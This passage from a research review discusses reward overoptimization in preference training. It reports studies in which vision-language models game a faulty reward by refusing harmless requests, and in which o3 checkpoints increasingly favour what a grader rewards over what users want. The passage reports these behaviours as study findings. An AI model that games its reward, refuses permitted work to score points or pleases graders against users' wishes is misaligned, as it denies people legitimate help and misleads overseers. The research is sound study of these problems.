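Correcting for length doesn't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and quality still rose and then fell. They also found that after DPO, the preferences of smaller, weaker models followed length more closely than those of larger models.

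Another early remedy was to combine several reward models, so that a policy couldn't exploit the mistakes of any one of them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that these ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. They worked best when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but even then the members shared some errors that a policy could exploit.

### Three algorithms under a faulty reward

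The choice of algorithm might still determine how much damage a bad reward does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. Their reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses with "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for length. The score did not depend on whether the request was harmful.

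One study compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping. A much larger model judged how many responses exploited the reward, for example by refusing a harmless request. With 2 billion parameters, 67.2% of DAPO's responses did, and about the same share of RLOO's. With 8 billion, the share was 45.5% for DAPO and still 67 to 68% for RLOO. GRPO's share stayed between 48 and 53% at every size.

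Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable. But GRPO gained reward most slowly in the 2B runs, and refusing everything maximizes this reward. GRPO may therefore have looked safer only because it had learned less by the end of training. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, as Gao and colleagues did for PPO and best-of-n, would distinguish robustness from slow learning.

In other runs, they kept GRPO and improved the reward. The table shows the share of responses that exploited it:

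| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice between answering and refusing | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also overlap with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for objects in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer helped at every model size. Adding the keyword check seems to have made results slightly worse, perhaps because a model could earn points by naming objects without using them in its answer. The increase at 2B was only about 7 of 320 responses, but the rate rose at all four sizes. On questions about charts, a check by a large vision model lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task changed along with the checker, so this is weak evidence that a more reliable checker caused the drop.

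At 8B, the gap between the best and worst algorithms was about 22 points, while the reference answers lowered the rate by 4.6 points. Reward quality therefore doesn't always outweigh the algorithm. This comparison doesn't establish that the algorithm matters more, though, because the two experiments used different data, starting models and rewards, and the algorithm test used an extremely bad reward. All three algorithms were online reinforcement learning methods and the rewards were fixed rules, so the study doesn't show how DPO would respond to equally faulty preference labels.

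### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change a model in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

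A model with this tendency could score well on any benchmark where the grader rewards what users want. The problem would appear only where the grader rewards something else. Since the versions came from a single run, the experiment shows that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, but not whether DPO on equal data would have produced it too.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If the prediction is right, the variety that developers usually value in training data could strengthen reward-seeking even as it improves benchmark scores. The prediction concerns reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle whether DPO would be safer in this respect.
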